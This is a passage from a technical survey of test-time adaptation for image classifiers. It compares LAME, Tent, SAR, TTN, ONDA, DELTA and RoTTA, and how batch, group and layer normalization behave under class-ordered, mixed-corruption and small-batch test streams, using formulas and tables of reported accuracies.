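$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(a_i\,\|\,q_i)-\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,a_i^{\top}a_j .$$

The first term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes departures from the network's original prediction. The second rewards agreement between images $i$ and $j$ in proportion to $w_{ij}$, the similarity of their features. LAME finds the solution by repeating the update

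$$a_{ik}\;\propto\;q_{ik}\,\exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_{jk}\Big)$$

until it settles. Suppose the network gives an image a 40% probability of being a car and 60% of being a truck, and three similar images, each with $w_{ij}=1$, are certainly cars. The update multiplies the car's 0.4 by $e^3\approx20$, and its probability rises to 93%.

LAME carries nothing over to the next batch, so errors cannot accumulate. It requires choosing a similarity measure but no learning rate, and it takes about half the time and memory of Tent. On the non-i.i.d. test streams of Boudiaf and colleagues, it improved accuracy by 6.7 points on average. Zhao and colleagues found that its accuracy on CIFAR100-C rose with the correlation, from 60.3% at $\delta=1$ to 65.4% at $\delta=0.1$, compared with 53.5% for the unadapted network.

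LAME lowers accuracy on shuffled data. Boudiaf and colleagues report a loss of about half a point in the worst cases, but Zhao and colleagues measured a fall from 53.5% to 50.8% on CIFAR100-C and from 18.0% to 17.2% on ImageNet-C. They linked each image to its five nearest neighbours. A shuffled batch of 200 images from 100 classes contains only about two images of each class, so most of those neighbours must belong to other classes.

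The larger drawback is that LAME leaves the corruption uncorrected. On CIFAR100-C with $\delta=0.5$, it raised accuracy on brightened images from 70.5% to 81.1%, compared with 74.2% for Tent with running statistics. On images with Gaussian noise, it raised accuracy only from 27.0% to 28.5%, while Tent with running statistics reached 59.7%. Making a prediction agree with those of neighbouring samples helps little when the network has misclassified most of those samples too.

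## Batch-norm networks compared with layer-norm and group-norm networks

An alternative to correcting only the outputs, as LAME does, is to start from a network that never averages over a batch. Layer normalization and group normalization compute the mean and variance separately for each image, so the order of a stream cannot bias these statistics. Tent can still make such a network collapse, because its gradient steps fit $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to whatever images are in the batch.

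### Which values each layer averages

Group normalization, which Wu and He introduced in 2018, divides a layer's channels into groups, usually 32. For image $b$ and the set $S_g$ of channels in group $g$, it computes

$$\mu_{b,g}=\frac{1}{|S_g|L}\sum_{c\in S_g}\sum_l x_{b,c,l},\qquad \sigma_{b,g}^2=\frac{1}{|S_g|L}\sum_{c\in S_g}\sum_l\left(x_{b,c,l}-\mu_{b,g}\right)^2 .$$

Layer normalization, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced in 2016, uses all $C$ channels together. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a list of $C$ numbers for each patch. There, the layer computes a separate mean and variance for every patch $l$:

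$$\mu_{b,l}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_c x_{b,c,l},\qquad \sigma_{b,l}^2=\frac{1}{C}\sum_c\left(x_{b,c,l}-\mu_{b,l}\right)^2 .$$

(Another version also averages over positions, which makes it the same as group normalization with a single group.) The remaining steps are the same as in batch normalization.

| Layer | Averages over | Separate mean for each | Values behind one mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch norm | Images and positions | Channel | 200,704 |
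| Group norm | Positions and the channels of a group | Image and group | 25,088 |
| Layer norm | Channels | Image and patch | 768 |

The last column assumes a batch of 64 images. The first two rows are for an early ResNet-50 layer with 256 channels of 56 × 56 positions, and the third is for ViT-Base, a common vision transformer.

Layer norm and group norm don't sum over the batch index $b$, so as long as the weights stay fixed, an image of a car gets the same features in a run of only cars as in a shuffled batch. These networks also have no stored normalization statistics for BN adapt to replace.

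Group normalization corrects part of the shift in each image using that image's own statistics. If a corruption adds 1 to all eight channels of a group, subtracting the group mean removes the change. If it adds 1 to only one of the eight, the group mean rises by 1/8, so subtracting it leaves that channel 7/8 too high and the other seven 1/8 too low. BN adapt would remove the shift in both cases, because it gives every channel its own mean.

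Low contrast shrinks all channels together, so dividing by an image's own standard deviation should cancel much of the effect. In tests by Niu and colleagues, an unadapted ResNet-50 with group normalization reached 36.3% accuracy on the contrast corruption, compared with 5.5% for one with batch normalization. This was the largest gap among the 15 corruptions, but the two networks were also trained differently.

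On these networks, Tent consists only of its gradient steps, and some software skips even those. *Adapting Without Gradients* (2026) ran standard implementations of Tent and of EATA, a related method that selects its samples, on four layer-norm networks. The code looked for batch-norm parameters, found none, and returned the unadapted model's exact predictions. A result in which Tent leaves a layer-norm network unchanged may therefore not be evidence of stability.

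### The same networks on shuffled and reordered streams

Niu and colleagues compared the three kinds of normalization layer in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) and extended the work in September 2025. They used publicly available weights for a ResNet-50 with batch normalization, a ResNet-50 with group normalization and a ViT-Base with layer normalization. They tested the networks on ImageNet-C with smaller batches, mixed corruptions or a skewed class order, changing one condition at a time.

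To skew the order, they went through the 1,000 classes in random order and drew 100 images at each step, with one class more likely than the others by a chosen ratio. As the ratio rose, Tent's accuracy with batch normalization fell severely. At an infinite ratio, the classes arrive one after another. These are accuracies at severity 5 from the extended version, with batches of 64 unless the heading says otherwise:

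| Network | No adaptation (%) | Tent, shuffled (%) | Tent, class order (%) | Tent, one image at a time (%) | Tent, 15 corruptions mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch norm | 18.0 | 42.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50, group norm | 30.6 | 25.1 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 13.4 |
| ViT-Base, layer norm | 29.9 | 47.9 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 16.5 |

Tent in class order is usually compared with no adaptation, and by that comparison the group-norm network loses 8.6 points. But Tent already loses 5.5 of those points on the shuffled stream, so class order explains at most the other 3.1. From the shuffled stream to the class-ordered one, Tent's accuracy falls by 40.5 points with batch normalization, 3.1 with group normalization and 0.6 with layer normalization. Each drop is measured within a single network, so neither the network's architecture nor its starting accuracy can directly account for it.

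On milder shifts, Tent even improved the group-norm network when test images arrived in class order. At severity 3, it raised accuracy from 54.1% to 55.4% for the group-norm network and from 53.8% to 69.5% for the layer-norm transformer, but lowered it from 39.8% to 3.4% for the batch-norm network. On ImageNet-R, also in class order, Tent raised accuracy from 40.8% to 41.7% with group normalization and from 43.1% to 45.2% with layer normalization, but lowered it from 36.2% to 6.6% with batch normalization.

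### Small batches

When the batch-norm network processes one image at a time, its accuracy is 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Each channel then subtracts that image's own mean, so the channel's average after normalization is exactly $\beta_c$ for every image. Group normalization keeps the differences between channels within a group, and layer normalization keeps the differences between channels in each patch.

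*Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) likewise found Tent more stable with group or layer normalization, but the learning rate also matters. For small batches, Niu and colleagues lowered it in proportion to the batch size. With one image per batch, they used 1/32 of the usual rate for a ResNet and 1/64 for the transformer. Gradients from a few images are noisy, and small batches also mean many more steps over the same stream.

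*Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reported much worse results for group normalization with small batches. A ResNetV2-50 with group normalization had an error of 72.8% on ImageNet-C before adaptation. Updating its normalization layers raised the error to 94.5% with batches of two and 85.6% with batches of four, and left it at 72.8% with batches of sixteen. In the same test, a batch-norm ResNet-50 had an error of 82.0% without adaptation, and 96.3%, 78.9% and 63.6% with batches of two, four and sixteen. Statistics that don't depend on the batch therefore don't guarantee good updates from two images. A learning rate too high for such small batches might explain the difference from the earlier results.

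### Mixed corruptions

Layer normalization protects much less when corruptions are mixed. The transformer's accuracy with Tent fell from 47.9% when it faced one corruption at a time to 16.5% when all 15 were mixed. No layer in this network pools statistics across corruptions, so the loss must come from Tent's gradient steps.

The two tests differ in length as well as mixing. The mixed stream has 750,000 images, which Tent processes without a reset, while the separate streams have 50,000 each. Niu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the instability of long-range entropy minimization, while Jiang and colleagues attribute it to conflicting gradients. In the latter's tests, gradients settled after about 1,000 steps when batches contained one kind of shift, but did not settle when batches contained several.

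At severity 3, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy on an equally long mixed stream from 53.8% to 70.2%, so neither length nor mixing is enough to cause collapse in a network that starts with reasonably good accuracy. The group-norm ResNet did collapse on the same stream, where its accuracy fell from 54.0% to 33.1%.

When Niu and colleagues increased the batch size from 64 to 1,024 for the batch-norm network on the mixed stream, Tent's accuracy at severity 5 rose from 2.3% to 16.4%, still below the unadapted network's 18.0%. They attribute the gain to better estimates of the statistics, but they used the same learning rate for all batch sizes, so larger batches also meant fewer gradient steps in which the network could collapse. Su and colleagues measured 17.5% accuracy for BN adapt on mixed ImageNet-C with batches of 64, which suggests that the gradient steps caused most of Tent's fall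 to 2.3%.

### Collapse without batch statistics

On the shuffled stream at severity 5, Tent works with batch normalization and fails with group normalization. Much of the difference comes from re-estimating the statistics, which raises the batch-norm ResNet's accuracy from 18.0% to about 31.5%. The gradient steps add another 11 points. A group-norm network gets no benefit from re-estimation, and on this stream the gradient steps lowered its accuracy.

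The averages include both improvements and complete failures. With the test images in class order, Tent improved the group-norm ResNet on four corruptions (brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression) and made it worse on the other eleven. On fog, the ResNet's accuracy fell from 33.6% to 1.8%. It was still only 3.1% when the images were shuffled, so class order was not the main cause of the drop.

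The transformer failed on only three corruptions:

| Corruption | No adaptation (%) | Tent, shuffled (%) | Tent, class order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 6.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Snow | 15.8 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Frost | 26.3 | 18.1 | 12.0 |

Snow was the only corruption on which class order turned the transformer's gain into a loss. On shot noise, the transformer collapsed regardless of class order.

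Niu and colleagues tracked one such collapse batch by batch in the group-norm ResNet, using shuffled images with Gaussian noise. At severity 3, the size of the gradient stayed stable. At severity 5, it rose sharply and then dropped to almost zero, while the network came to predict the same class for every image.

The two-class entropy formula implies the drop, since its slope approaches zero as predictions become confident. The spike is harder to explain, because the slope with respect to the log-odds never exceeds about 0.22, and the slope with respect to the output scores is also bounded for 1,000 classes. So either small changes in $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have begun to move the scores much further, or gradients from different images, which used to partly cancel, have begun to point the same way.

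Niu and colleagues suspect that certain noisy images with large gradients cause the collapse. They tested whether capping the gradient's norm would prevent it, using the transformer on images with shot noise, presented in class order. A cap of 1.0 did not prevent collapse. A cap of 0.1 did, but accuracy was barely above that of the unadapted network. Capping shrinks a gradient without changing its direction, so many small steps can still lead to collapse.

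The class a network collapses onto seems to depend partly on the network's bias before adaptation. Niu and colleagues passed the average feature of all the images through the classifier to see which class it favored. In at least five of eight collapses, Tent ended up predicting that class. This fits Nielen and colleagues' earlier finding that group-norm networks can collapse onto a class they already over-predict.

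An experiment by Niu and colleagues supports this explanation. Before running Tent on the group-norm ResNet, they took six gradient steps that made the network's features less correlated with one another and its prediction from the average of those features less certain. On Gaussian-noise images ordered by class, these steps raised Tent's accuracy from 2.6% to 33.5%, compared with 17.9% without adaptation. Since Tent itself was unchanged, the network's initial state must have contributed to the collapse.

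Group normalization may also have its own weakness. When a few channels in a group have large positive values, subtracting the group mean pushes the others below zero, and the next operation in a ResNet sets negative values to zero. In the group-norm ResNet, the share of final features with an average size below 0.01 rose from 0.9% before adaptation to 32.7% after Tent. The batch-norm ResNet had no such features before or after. Niu and colleagues do not test whether these near-zero features help cause the collapse or merely accompany it.

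### SAR: filtering images and seeking a flat minimum

SAR, the method that Niu and colleagues built for group-norm and layer-norm networks, changes which images Tent learns from and where it measures the gradient. For each batch, it proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the entropy of every prediction and leave out images above $0.4\ln 1000\approx2.76$. That is the entropy of a prediction spread evenly over about 16 classes.
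2. From the remaining images, compute the entropy gradient with respect to the adapted parameters $\theta$, which are values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
3. Move $\theta$ a distance $\rho=0.05$ in the direction in which entropy rises fastest, and compute the gradient again there.
4. Return to the original $\theta$ and take the step with this second gradient.
5. Keep a moving average of the entropy loss, and restore the original parameters if it falls below 0.2.

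With $E$ for the average entropy of the selected images and $\eta$ for the learning rate, steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla E(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla E(\theta)\rVert},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla E(\theta+\epsilon).$$

The filter uses entropy instead of gradient size because gradient sizes vary between networks and corruptions, while entropy always lies between 0 and $\ln 1000$. High-entropy images often have large gradients, but some images with confident predictions do too, and these pass the filter. To handle them, the second gradient lowers an approximation of the highest entropy within a distance $\rho$ of $\theta$, which favors parameters around which entropy stays low in every direction. A large, misguided step from such a flat minimum changes the loss less than it would from a narrow one.

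These are the accuracies at severity 5 as Niu and colleagues added each part:

| Method | Group norm, class order (%) | Group norm, mixed (%) | Layer norm, class order (%) | Layer norm, mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6 | 30.6 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Tent | 22.0 | 13.4 | 47.3 | 16.5 |
| With the filter | 31.7 | 38.1 | 53.1 | 55.2 |
| With the flat-minimum step | 37.0 | 38.2 | 54.5 | 57.1 |
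| With the reset | 37.0 | 38.2 | 58.2 | 57.1 |

On the mixed streams, the filter brings nearly all of the improvement. The flat-minimum step matters more for the group-norm network in class order, especially on fog, where accuracy was 2.4% with the filter alone and 49.3% with both. The reset rescues the transformer on snow, from 19.7% to 49.1%. (SAR also leaves the normalization layers in the last part of the network fixed, whereas Tent updates all of them, so this restriction may account for some of the improvement.)

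The extra computation is small because few images pass the filter. On 50,000 images with Gaussian noise, SAR with the group-norm ResNet used only 12,710 for its updates and took 115 seconds, while Tent took 110.

SAR does not prevent every failure. When test images arrived in class order, it lowered the group-norm ResNet's accuracy from 18.7% to 7.1% on elastic distortion and from 40.4% to 23.9% on snow. A later version, SAR², also keeps the features of different classes apart during adaptation. It reached 54.0% on elastic distortion and 56.1% on snow.

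### Architecture, pre-training and starting accuracy

A transformer differs from a ResNet in far more than its normalization. The two ResNets were also trained differently, since the batch-norm network uses torchvision's older standard weights and the group-norm network uses weights from a newer training recipe. The transformer was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million images, and then trained on the usual 1,000 classes. Pre-training can matter a great deal, as Schneider and colleagues saw with their Instagram-trained networks.

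Starting accuracy is easier to rule out as the main explanation. The batch-norm ResNet starts lower than the others at severity 5, but Tent in class order also lowered its accuracy on brightness, where it starts well, from 59.0% to 5.0%. Tent in class order lowered the group-norm ResNet's accuracy by 8.6 points and raised the transformer's by 17.4, although the two started at nearly the same accuracy, 30.6% and 29.9%.

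The transformer's advantage in stability over the group-norm ResNet probably comes more from its architecture or pre-training than from layer normalization. Niu and colleagues tested ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with layer normalization, in a version trained only on the usual 1,000 classes. With test images in class order at severity 5, Tent lowered ConvNeXt's average accuracy from 47.7% to 29.4%. Accuracy rose on brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression and fell on the other eleven corruptions, the same split as for the group-norm ResNet.

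Niu and colleagues conclude that the group-norm ResNet is better suited to test-time training (TTT) and the transformer to Tent. TTT adapts a network by training it to predict how far an image has been rotated. With TTT, the transformer's accuracy varied widely between runs with different sample orders, while the group-norm ResNet's accuracy was stable.

The two ResNets allow the closer comparison of normalization because they share the same convolutional design. Class order lowers Tent's accuracy by 40.5 points on the ResNet with batch normalization and by 3.1 on the one with group normalization. Different training recipes could affect this gap but are unlikely to explain most of it. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, BN adapt, which takes no gradient steps, lost most of its accuracy on ImageNet-C under strong class correlation, and a group-norm network has no statistics that could go wrong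 in this way.

*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) compares the same three combinations of architecture and normalization, so it has the same confounds. It tests SAR on ImageNet-C streams that include objects outside the 1,000 classes. As the share of these unknown objects rose from 25% to 75%, accuracy on the known classes fell from 29.6% to 18.4% for the batch-norm ResNet and from 35.3% to 28.7% for the group-norm ResNet. It rose from 54.4% to 55.6% for the layer-norm transformer.

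When the unknown objects arrived in separate batches, the group-norm ResNet's accuracy with SAR was 31.4%, regardless of how many of these batches came between the useful ones. Niu and colleagues report 30.6% for this kind of network without adaptation, so SAR may have been stable here mainly because it changed very little. With no unknown objects, SAR reached 31.7% with batch normalization and 31.4% with group normalization, although the batch-norm network had started at only 18.2%. Choosing a group-norm network for its stability can therefore mean giving up most of the gain from adaptation on an easy stream.

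A cleaner comparison would train one architecture twice with the same data and training settings, changing only the normalization layer, and run both networks on shuffled and reordered versions of the same images. The architecture need not be a ResNet, since Jiang and colleagues apply FIND to vision transformers with batch normalization. Reporting BN adapt and Tent separately for the batch-norm network would show how much of any difference comes from the statistics and how much from the gradient steps.

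## Averaging, anchoring and per-sample correction of the statistics

A batch-norm network can often still be used on a skewed stream if its layers compute their means and variances differently. Averaging these statistics over several thousand images prevents nearly all the damage when runs of one class are short. Mixing in the source statistics limits the harm from a bad batch but leaves part of the corruption uncorrected. A layer can also correct each image with that image's own statistics, which makes the order of the stream irrelevant but requires retraining the network.

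### Blending in the source statistics

As described earlier, Schneider and colleagues proposed a blend in 2020 that gives the statistics of a test batch of $n$ images the weight $n/(N+n)$ and the source statistics the rest. The method works on any trained batch-norm network. It assumes that the $n$ images are independent, so that a larger batch gives more reliable statistics.

The blend does well on shuffled data. *TTN* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared it with each of its two components on a WideResNet-40-2, one corruption at a time at the highest severity. The table gives classification errors for batches of 200, four and one, with the paper's own method in the last row.

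| Statistics | CIFAR10-C, 200 (%) | 4 (%) | 1 (%) | CIFAR100-C, 200 (%) | 4 (%) | 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 46.8 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| BN adapt | 14.5 | 26.3 | 90.0 | 39.3 | 59.1 | 99.0 |
| Schneider's blend | 12.2 | 14.5 | 16.1 | 36.6 | 41.2 | 44.0 |
| TTN | 11.7 | 13.9 | 18.0 | 35.6 | 41.1 | 57.7 |

The blend has a lower error than source statistics and BN adapt at every batch size, even with 200 images. However, Zhao and colleagues tried it and saw no significant improvement, and its effect varied from dataset to dataset.

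The independence assumption fails on a skewed stream. In the two-class channel used earlier, the source mean is 0 and class A has mean +1. With $N=16$, a batch of eight A images moves the blended mean to 0.33, while a batch of 64 moves it to 0.80. The larger batch does more harm because the formula counts 64 images of one class as 64 independent samples. If they carried only as much information about the class mixture as four independent images, counting them as four would reduce their weight to 20%. A larger $N$ would also help, but then the layer would correct less of the fog.

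### A separate weight for each channel

TTN replaces the single weight with one for each channel $c$:

$$\mu_c=\alpha_c\hat\mu_c+(1-\alpha_c)\mu_{\text{source},c},$$

$$\sigma_c^2=\alpha_c\hat\sigma_c^2+(1-\alpha_c)\sigma_{\text{source},c}^2+\alpha_c(1-\alpha_c)\left(\hat\mu_c-\mu_{\text{source},c}\right)^2 .$$

The last term accounts for the distance between the two means, like the between-batch term that running variances usually lack.

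The weights come from an extra training phase between ordinary training and deployment. It needs labelled source data but leaves the network's own weights alone:

1. For clean training images and for augmented copies that imitate a domain shift, compute the gradients of the labelled loss with respect to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in every channel.
2. Compare the clean and augmented gradients by cosine similarity, and give each channel a score between 0 and 1 that is high when they differ.
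3. Square the score and use it as the starting value of $\alpha_c$.
4. Train only the $\alpha_c$ on augmented images, with a penalty for moving far from the starting values.

A channel that reacts strongly to a domain shift thus relies more on the test batch's statistics. This assumes that the augmentations affect the same channels as the real shift. Lim and colleagues report that the choice of augmentation matters little.

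In the table above, TTN has the lowest error with batches of 200 and four. With one image at a time on CIFAR100-C, its error is 11 points higher than the unadapted network's. The weights $\alpha_c$ do not shrink with the batch, so a channel with $\alpha_c=0.9$ gives the statistics of a single image the same weight as those of 200. Schneider's blend automatically lowers the weight for smaller batches and has a lower average error over six batch sizes on CIFAR100-C, 40.0% compared with 42.3% for TTN.

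TTN can also supply the statistics for Tent. This usually lowered Tent's error, for example from 90.0% to 17.9% with single images from CIFAR10-C. But on a sequence of changing CIFAR100-C corruptions with batches of 200, it raised the error from 36.1% to 43.5%.

The main tests vary batch size and domain but not class order. The procedure does not lower $\alpha_c$ in a channel that responds strongly to both fog and cars, so with $\alpha_c=0.9$, a batch of only cars would remove 90% of that channel's average evidence for cars. Using batches with few classes in the extra training phase might adjust the weights to prevent this, because the labelled loss would then penalize the lost evidence.

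### ONDA and the moving average in DELTA

A blend of source and test-batch statistics retains nothing from earlier test batches, so pedestrians seen ten minutes ago cannot balance the cars in view now. ONDA instead carries information from earlier frames forward in running statistics. Mancini, Karaoguz and colleagues (2018) designed it in *Kitting in the Wild through Online Domain Adaptation* for robots that gather parts into kits while light and background change. The robot classifies each frame with the running statistics, which start from the source statistics. After every $n_t$ frames, it computes their mean and variance, multiplies the variance by $n_t/(n_t-1)$, and moves the running values toward the results with momentum $m$.

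Mancini and colleagues photographed nine hand tools under 12 combinations of lighting, camera and background, about 4,500 images in all. They state that ONDA matched a method that had images of the new conditions during training. They started from the source statistics so that the robot could work without a calibration phase.

DELTA's average, which Zhao and colleagues call TEMA, follows nearly the same rule, but it averages standard deviations instead of variances and by default starts from the first test batch. Like ONDA, it requires no change to training.

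This moving average raised BN adapt's accuracy on correlated CIFAR100-C from 27.3% to 63.5%, but BN adapt was still less accurate than source statistics on five of the 15 corruptions. The largest loss was on impulse noise, where accuracy fell from 60.6% to 55.2%. Class order is probably not the cause, since BN adapt also loses accuracy on impulse noise when the images are shuffled.

### Why ONDA fails on CIFAR10-C

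Gong and colleagues found that ONDA's error on CIFAR100-C was 49.6% on a correlated stream and 46.5% on a shuffled one. The gap was much larger on CIFAR10-C, where the error was 63.6% on the correlated stream and 21.7% on the shuffled one. Momentum cannot explain why the gaps differ, because the tests on both datasets used $m=0.1$ and updated the statistics after every ten images.

ONDA's memory is short because each update uses only 10 images. If the images are independent, its running mean is as steady as a plain average of 19 updates, or 190 images. For CIFAR100-C, DELTA uses $m=0.05$ and batches of 200, which is equivalent to averaging 39 batches, or 7,800 images.

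How much this matters depends on the length of the runs. Suppose the stream consists of runs of equal length, each with a randomly chosen class. The squared weights of all the runs in the average then determine the typical error of the mean at the end of a run. The table gives this error as a multiple of $\eta$, again the square root of the share of a channel's variance due to class, and leaves out within-class noise.

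| Statistics | Equivalent plain average | Runs of 50 images | Runs of 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN adapt, batches of 64 | 64 images | 0.81 $\eta$ | 1.00 $\eta$ |
| ONDA, as Gong and colleagues set it | 190 images | 0.51 $\eta$ | 0.99 $\eta$ |
| DELTA's average | 7,800 images | 0.08 $\eta$ | 0.25 $\eta$ |

After a run of 500 images of the same class, ONDA is practically as wrong as BN adapt. Runs that long are possible on CIFAR10-C but not on CIFAR100-C, which has only 100 images per class for each corruption. This fits the two error rates, although Gong and colleagues do not state how long their runs are.

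Sorted ImageNet-C complicates the explanation. Every run there has exactly 50 images, yet ONDA's error was 89.0%, compared with 75.9% on shuffled images. Its accuracy fell from 24.1% to 11.0%, a much larger relative loss than on CIFAR100-C. One possible reason is that ImageNet's usual numbering places similar classes together, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Sorting by these numbers would put thousands of dog images in a row, which would amount to a single long run for the features that dogs share. The runs on CIFAR100-C could also be much shorter than 100 images, since the Dirichlet draw splits each class over several pieces of the stream.

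ONDA gives mixed results on recordings in their natural order. On the accelerometer data in HARTH, its error was 69.3%, no better than BN adapt's 68.6%. On the phone data in ExtraSensory, ONDA had an error of 48.2%, compared with 56.0% for BN adapt and 50.2% without adaptation.

Run length and memory could together explain much of the pattern, but these tests do not vary them separately. Repeating the CIFAR10-C test with 200 images per update and $m=0.05$ would show whether a longer memory is enough. A longer memory would also slow the response to a change of domain.

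Zhao and colleagues lengthened the memory much further for their YouTube stream by setting $m=0.001$. With batches of 200, the stream has about 245 batches, so the starting values still have 78% of the weight at its end. DELTA's full method with Tent reached 75.7% accuracy there, compared with 74.0% for source statistics and 51.4% for BN adapt. This result shows that nearly constant statistics can work well on video, but it is weaker evidence for averaging because the average still mostly reflected its starting values.

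### A momentum chosen from the batch size

*Unraveling Batch Normalization* also has a rule called TEMA, but this one chooses the momentum. Su and colleagues want the average to cover about as many classes as a training batch did, without reaching back further than necessary. Let $N_m$ be the number of images in the batches that count as effective at momentum $m$. Their formula for the expected number of different classes among $N$ images simplifies to

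$$D(N)=\frac{KN}{N+K-1}$$

for $K$ classes. The rule tries $m=1$, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and picks the value that minimizes

$$\left|\frac{D(N_{\text{train}})}{D(N_m)}-1\right|+0.01\,\frac{N_m}{N_{\text{train}}},$$

where $N_{\text{train}}$ is the training batch size.

For CIFAR10-C and a training batch of 128, this gives $m=1$ for test batches of 200 or 64, $m=0.1$ for 16 or 4, and $m=0.01$ for 2 or 1. The momentum depends only on the two batch sizes and the number of classes, not on the images, although Su and colleagues call it adaptive.

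Su and colleagues then blend the running statistics with the source statistics in each layer. The source receives between 0 and 50% of the weight, with more in layers where the two sets of statistics differ more, for the sake of stability. TTN does roughly the opposite, giving the test batch the most weight where a domain shift has the largest effect. On a skewed stream, Su and colleagues' choice seems safer, because a large difference can also come from a run of one class. However, it gives the least correction to the layers with the largest real shift.

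The method needs no extra training. These are errors on ImageNet-C as the corruptions change, for different batch sizes:

| Statistics | 64 (%) | 16 (%) | 4 (%) | 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| BN adapt | 68.6 | 70.8 | 83.1 | 99.2 |
| Moving average with chosen momentum | 66.2 | 66.6 | 69.8 | 84.7 |
| The same with source blend by layer | 64.2 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 68.8 |
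| Schneider's blend | 64.1 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 68.1 |

With single images, the moving average alone is worse than no adaptation, and adding the source statistics lowers the error by 16 points. Schneider's blend, which keeps no history, does about as well as the full method at every batch size. Keeping history helps much more on CIFAR10-C. With one image at a time, the full method had an error of 21.1%, compared with 37.5% for Schneider's blend, which gives a single image too little weight to correct much of the corruption.

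Su and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes i.i.d. samples. On a correlated stream, this assumption makes the rule choose wrongly. For CIFAR10-C with batches of 64, the rule sets $m=1$ because 64 shuffled images contain nearly all ten classes. But $m=1$ is BN adapt, which had an error of 73.4% on a correlated stream in tests by Gong and colleagues. Blending in the source statistics would reduce the error, though they never get more than half of the weight. A rule based on the number of classes in the recent stream would choose a longer average, but it would need reliable pseudo-labels.

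### Why Tent fails with a running average

DELTA's average improves BN adapt, but it lowered Tent's accuracy on shuffled CIFAR100-C from 68.5% to 21.8%, far below the unadapted network. On the correlated stream, Tent with the average reached 26.2%. The classes in the shuffled stream are balanced and the running statistics are accurate, so the gradient steps must be causing the drop.

Zhao and colleagues trace it to a problem that Ioffe and Szegedy had already described for training. Suppose that a gradient step in one layer adds the same amount $b$ to all inputs of the next batch-norm layer. That layer's output is

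$$y_i=\frac{x_i+b-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

With batch statistics, $\mu$ also contains $b$, so the shift cancels. The gradient with respect to $b$ is zero, and Tent does not update it. With running statistics, the gradient calculation treats $\mu$ as a constant, so the gradient with respect to $b$ is generally not zero, and Tent takes a step that appears to lower the entropy.

Over the following batches, the running mean adjusts to the shift and cancels its effect. At $m=0.05$, 64% of the effect is gone after 20 batches. The gradient then points in the same direction as before and Tent takes another step, so $b$ can grow without limit and without any lasting effect. In a real network, the cancellation is only approximate.

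The same happens with scale. Doubling all the inputs to a layer leaves its outputs unchanged under batch statistics but makes them larger under fixed statistics. Larger outputs often make predictions more confident, which lowers the entropy that Tent minimizes, so growth in $\gamma$ probably contributes to the failure. Zhao and colleagues describe the general result as unlimited growth of the model's parameters.

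### Batch renormalization

DELTA's repair is to normalize with batch statistics and then convert the result to what the running statistics would have given. Ioffe introduced this technique, batch renormalization, for training in 2017. Zhao and colleagues' test-time version computes

$$y=\frac{x-\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}\,r+d,\qquad r=\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{run}}},\qquad d=\frac{\hat\mu-\mu_{\text{run}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}},$$

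where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ describe the current batch and $\mu_{\text{run}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ are the running values. Substituting $r$ and $d$ gives

$$y=\frac{x-\hat\mu}{\sigma_{\text{run}}}+\frac{\hat\mu-\mu_{\text{run}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}}=\frac{x-\mu_{\text{run}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}},$$

so the output is the same as with running statistics alone.

For example, after five batches of A in the two-class channel, the running mean is 0.41 and the running standard deviation is 1.26. The current batch has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, which gives $r=0.79$ and $d=0.47$. An image with the value 2 becomes 1 under batch statistics, and the correction then gives $1\times0.79+0.47=1.26$. Normalizing directly with the running statistics also gives 1.26.

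Only the gradient changes. Backpropagation treats $r$ and $d$ as constants but differentiates through $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$. A common shift or rescaling of the inputs therefore has no gradient again, and Tent stops making such changes. Accuracy returned to 68.8% on the shuffled stream and reached 64.1% on the correlated one. During training, the technique needs a warm-up phase and limits on $r$ and $d$. Zhao and colleagues drop both because their network is already trained, so momentum is the only new setting.

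Renormalization adds little when the batch statistics are already good. On shuffled CIFAR100-C with batches of 200, it did not improve Tent. With small batches it matters far more, provided that the average starts in the right place. DELTA's full method, which also re-weights classes, had an accuracy of 69.8% with batches of 128. With one image at a time, it kept 69.1% when the average started from the source statistics, but only 65.4% when it started from the first test image. (As in the earlier small-batch test of Tent, the gradient steps used a larger pool of recent images.)

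### RoTTA's robust batch norm

RoTTA, by Yuan and colleagues, also starts a moving average from the source statistics, but updates it with images from a memory balanced by predicted class. The network classifies arriving images using only these averaged statistics. A batch of only cars therefore affects the statistics only through the few of its images that enter the memory. The layer can be used in any trained batch-norm network, and its main assumption is that the predicted classes are accurate enough to keep the memory balanced.

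Yuan and colleagues tested their full method on streams where correlated classes and changing corruptions occur together. Its average error was lower than that of the best earlier method by more than 5.9 points on CIFAR10-C and 5.5 on CIFAR100-C. The method also changes how the network learns, so these gains do not measure the effect of the normalization layer alone.

RoTTA takes gradient steps while normalizing with running statistics, but it evidently does not collapse as Tent did with DELTA's average. Part of the reason may be that it predicts with a second copy of the network that slowly follows the trained copy. So the mismatch between gradient and normalization is a serious risk, but whether it makes a model collapse depends on the rest of the method.

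### Correcting one image at a time

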